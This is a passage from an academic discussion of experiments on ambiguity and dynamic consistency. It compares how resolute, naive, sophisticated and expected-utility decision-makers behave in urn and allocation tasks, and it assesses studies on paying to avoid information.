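An experimenter who sees only the final bet cannot tell why a subject made it. The table gives predictions for the original urn tree with the safe option s. It covers three maxmin agents, who consider any probability of blue from 0 to 2/3 possible, and two expected-utility agents, who each assign blue a single probability.

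| Agent | Choices if green pays 0 | Choices if green pays 1 | Best plan at the start if green pays 1 | Would pay to bind herself to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, P(blue) = 0.3 | c, amber | c, amber | c then amber | nothing |
| Expected utility, P(blue) = 0.4 | c, blue | c, blue | c then blue | nothing |
| Resolute | c, amber | c, blue | c then blue | nothing |
| Naive | c, amber | c, amber | c then blue | nothing |
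| Sophisticated | c, amber | s | c then blue | up to 1/6 |

When green pays 1, the resolute and naive agents each behave like a different expected-utility agent. Changing the green prize distinguishes the resolute agent from an expected-utility agent. The naive agent makes the same choices as a single expected-utility agent in both trees, so the experimenter also has to ask her which plan she prefers at the start. Only the sophisticated agent gives something up to avoid her later choice, either by taking s or by paying for a binding bet.

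An agent might commit to a plan, work backwards with a rectangular set of priors, or play an equilibrium between successive selves. Yan proves that if these three approaches do not always value a future payoff equally, then at least two of them lead to different decisions in some choice between a risky payoff and a sure one. But the right sure payoff depends on the subject's set of priors, which the experimenter does not know.

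The stakes may also be small. If a subject thinks the probability of blue is within 0.05 of 1/3 and the prize is €10, a binding bet is worth at most 25 cents more to her than the safe option, so a subject who ignores the difference may be careless rather than naive.

The Mannheim and Rotterdam experiments both compare subjects' plans with their later choices, and neither lets subjects pay to restrict those later choices. This design can separate resolute subjects from those who reverse, but it cannot show whether those who reverse are naive or sophisticated.

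### Inferring types from allocations

Two other experiments are designed to identify all the types by asking subjects to divide money between uncertain outcomes many times. A subject who foresees her second division should make a different first division from one who does not.

In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2020, published in 2021), Georgalos analysed the choices of 58 subjects in 60 problems. The subjects watched a transparent machine blow 20 balls around, 4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow, too fast for them to count. In each problem, a subject divided tokens among the three colours. A computer then announced, for example, that the ball drawn was not blue. The subject lost the tokens on blue and could divide the rest again between red and yellow. At the end, the experimenters played one problem for real money.

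Georgalos fitted expected utility and three versions of α-maxmin (resolute, naive and sophisticated) to each subject. The resolute agent never moves her tokens, and the naive agent first divides them the same way. In Georgalos's example with equal returns on all colours, the ambiguity-averse naive agent shifts tokens towards the less likely colour after the news, and the sophisticated agent shifts them the other way.

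The α-maxmin models have six parameters and expected utility has four, so they always fit at least as well. Under a strict significance test of the improvement in fit, 28 subjects were expected-utility maximisers, 18 sophisticated, 9 naive and 3 resolute. Under a looser test, five of the expected-utility subjects were reclassified, two as sophisticated and three as naive. The ordering also depends on which other types the analyst includes. When Georgalos added an expected-utility agent whose attitude to risk changes after the news, 17% of subjects fitted that type best and the sophisticated share fell from 31% to 24%.

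Even a good fit does not show that these 18 subjects foresaw a conflict with their later selves. Georgalos's formula for the sophisticated type multiplies a weighted probability of each announcement by weighted probabilities for what follows it. A recursive α-maxmin agent values a plan in a similar way, and she has no such conflict. The subjects may therefore have worked backwards without ever expecting to do something they wanted to prevent.

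Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (2023), found a very different distribution of types. They gave 116 economics students in Bari 35 problems each, and paid half of the students for one problem chosen at random. In each problem, a subject divided 40 tokens, worth €20, between left and right. The computer picked a side, she lost the tokens on the other, and she divided the rest between left and right again. The computer then picked a side for the second and last time. Instead of stated probabilities, she saw boxes of flickering squares in two colours, in proportions that matched the true probabilities.

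| Best-fitting type | Balls, paid (58) | Squares, paid (58) | Squares, unpaid (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| Resolute | 5% | 36% | 24% |
| Sophisticated | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Naive (balls) or myopic (squares) | 16% | 5% | 9% |

Part of the conflict comes from differing definitions. Georgalos treats any change in the allocation as dynamic inconsistency, so sophisticated subjects count as inconsistent. Caferra and colleagues call these subjects consistent because they do what they planned. Their myopic type also differs from the naive agent in the other studies. A myopic agent treats the first division as though it were the last. A naive agent plans for both stages and then replans, and none of their four types describes her. Since she makes the same first division as a resolute agent, their procedure may well have classified some naive subjects as resolute.

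The tasks also differ in whether news can destroy a hedge. In the urn tree, ruling out a colour can do so. In the task with squares, the two stages use separate boxes, and nothing links the proportions in one box to those in another. A set of priors that matches this task is rectangular, so a maxmin subject would have no reason to reverse her plan. Only a subject who gives weight to both the worst and the best case would have a reason to. The small number of myopic subjects is therefore weak evidence that people keep to their plans when news threatens a hedge.

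Caferra and colleagues conclude that payment makes ambiguity more salient, because more of the paid subjects were resolute and fewer maximised expected utility. The evidence is thin. Of the 58 paid subjects, 21 were resolute, against 14 of the 58 unpaid subjects, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

Both studies find that expected utility describes about half of the paid subjects or more. This is partly because the fitting method penalises models with more parameters, but choices made at a single moment also support the result. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices are as consistent with expected utility when probabilities are unknown as when they are known, though subjects differ widely and there is more room for other models when probabilities are unknown. Resolute, naive and sophisticated behaviour coincide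 for subjects who maximise expected utility, so no choice in a decision tree could distinguish the three.

### Do people pay to avoid information?

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, measured how much money information was worth to 115 subjects in Heidelberg. The subjects considered two urns with the same description. Each urn held 21 balls: 5 green balls marked 1, 5 blue balls marked 2, and 11 others, each either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. A subject could bet on a low number (1 or 2) or a high one (3 or 4).

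1. For the first urn, she chose a bet without knowing the colour of the ball. A high number wins with probability 11/21, whatever the mix. The bet paid €10 if she won and €4 if she lost.
2. For the second urn, the experimenters announced the ball's colour before she chose. If it was green, for example, the chance of a high number depended on how many of the 11 unknown balls were green, and could be anything from 0 to 11/16. The bet paid €10.50 or €4.50.
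3. She then chose which of her two bets to keep.

A subject with a single prior would take the second bet and the extra €0.50, but 62% of the subjects kept the first bet. The share was 77% among those who disliked ambiguity in two separate questions. Among ambiguity-averse subjects, 51% changed their bet when they knew the colour, compared with 28% of the others.

This is the only one of these experiments in which subjects give up money to avoid information, but it does not measure foresight. By the time a subject chose between the bets, she already knew the colour of the ball from the second urn. She was comparing a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, so a naive maxmin agent would refuse the bonus as readily as a sophisticated one. Suppose instead that she had to choose before the announcement. By the standards she held then, the worst that her later self could do was to bet on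 a low number, which cuts her chance of winning by 1/21. That is worth about €0.29 if she is neutral to risk, so a sophisticated agent would have taken the €0.50. (An agent with recursive preferences might still have refused it.)

Ambiguity aversion also leaves much of the refusal unexplained. Of the 68 subjects whom the separate questions classified as neutral, 37 gave up the money too. Some of them may dislike ambiguity too little for those questions to detect, but €0.50 is a lot to give up over a slight dislike. Complexity could also be a reason, since the known colour makes the odds harder to work out, but the published version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (Pasichnichenko and Kops), rules out that explanation.

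Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (published in 2023), asked subjects to value a bet with known odds and then gave them a message about it. Whether the message was true depended on a draw from an Ellsberg urn. Under prior-by-prior updating, this should cause dilation, as in the example with two coins, and ambiguity-averse subjects should value the bet less. They did not change their valuation. Ambiguity-seeking subjects raised theirs substantially, as the theory predicts. Subjects did react noticeably when the bet itself was on an ambiguous urn.

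If the ambiguity-averse subjects are typical, a sophisticated person has little reason to avoid messages of ambiguous reliability, because they will not change what she thinks of her bet. This fits the results of Pasichnichenko and Kops, whose subjects placed a negative value on information that made hedging impossible, while information of ambiguous reliability did not reproduce the refusals. A person can ignore a message that may be false and keep using the odds she started with, but learning the colour of a ball removes her hedge.
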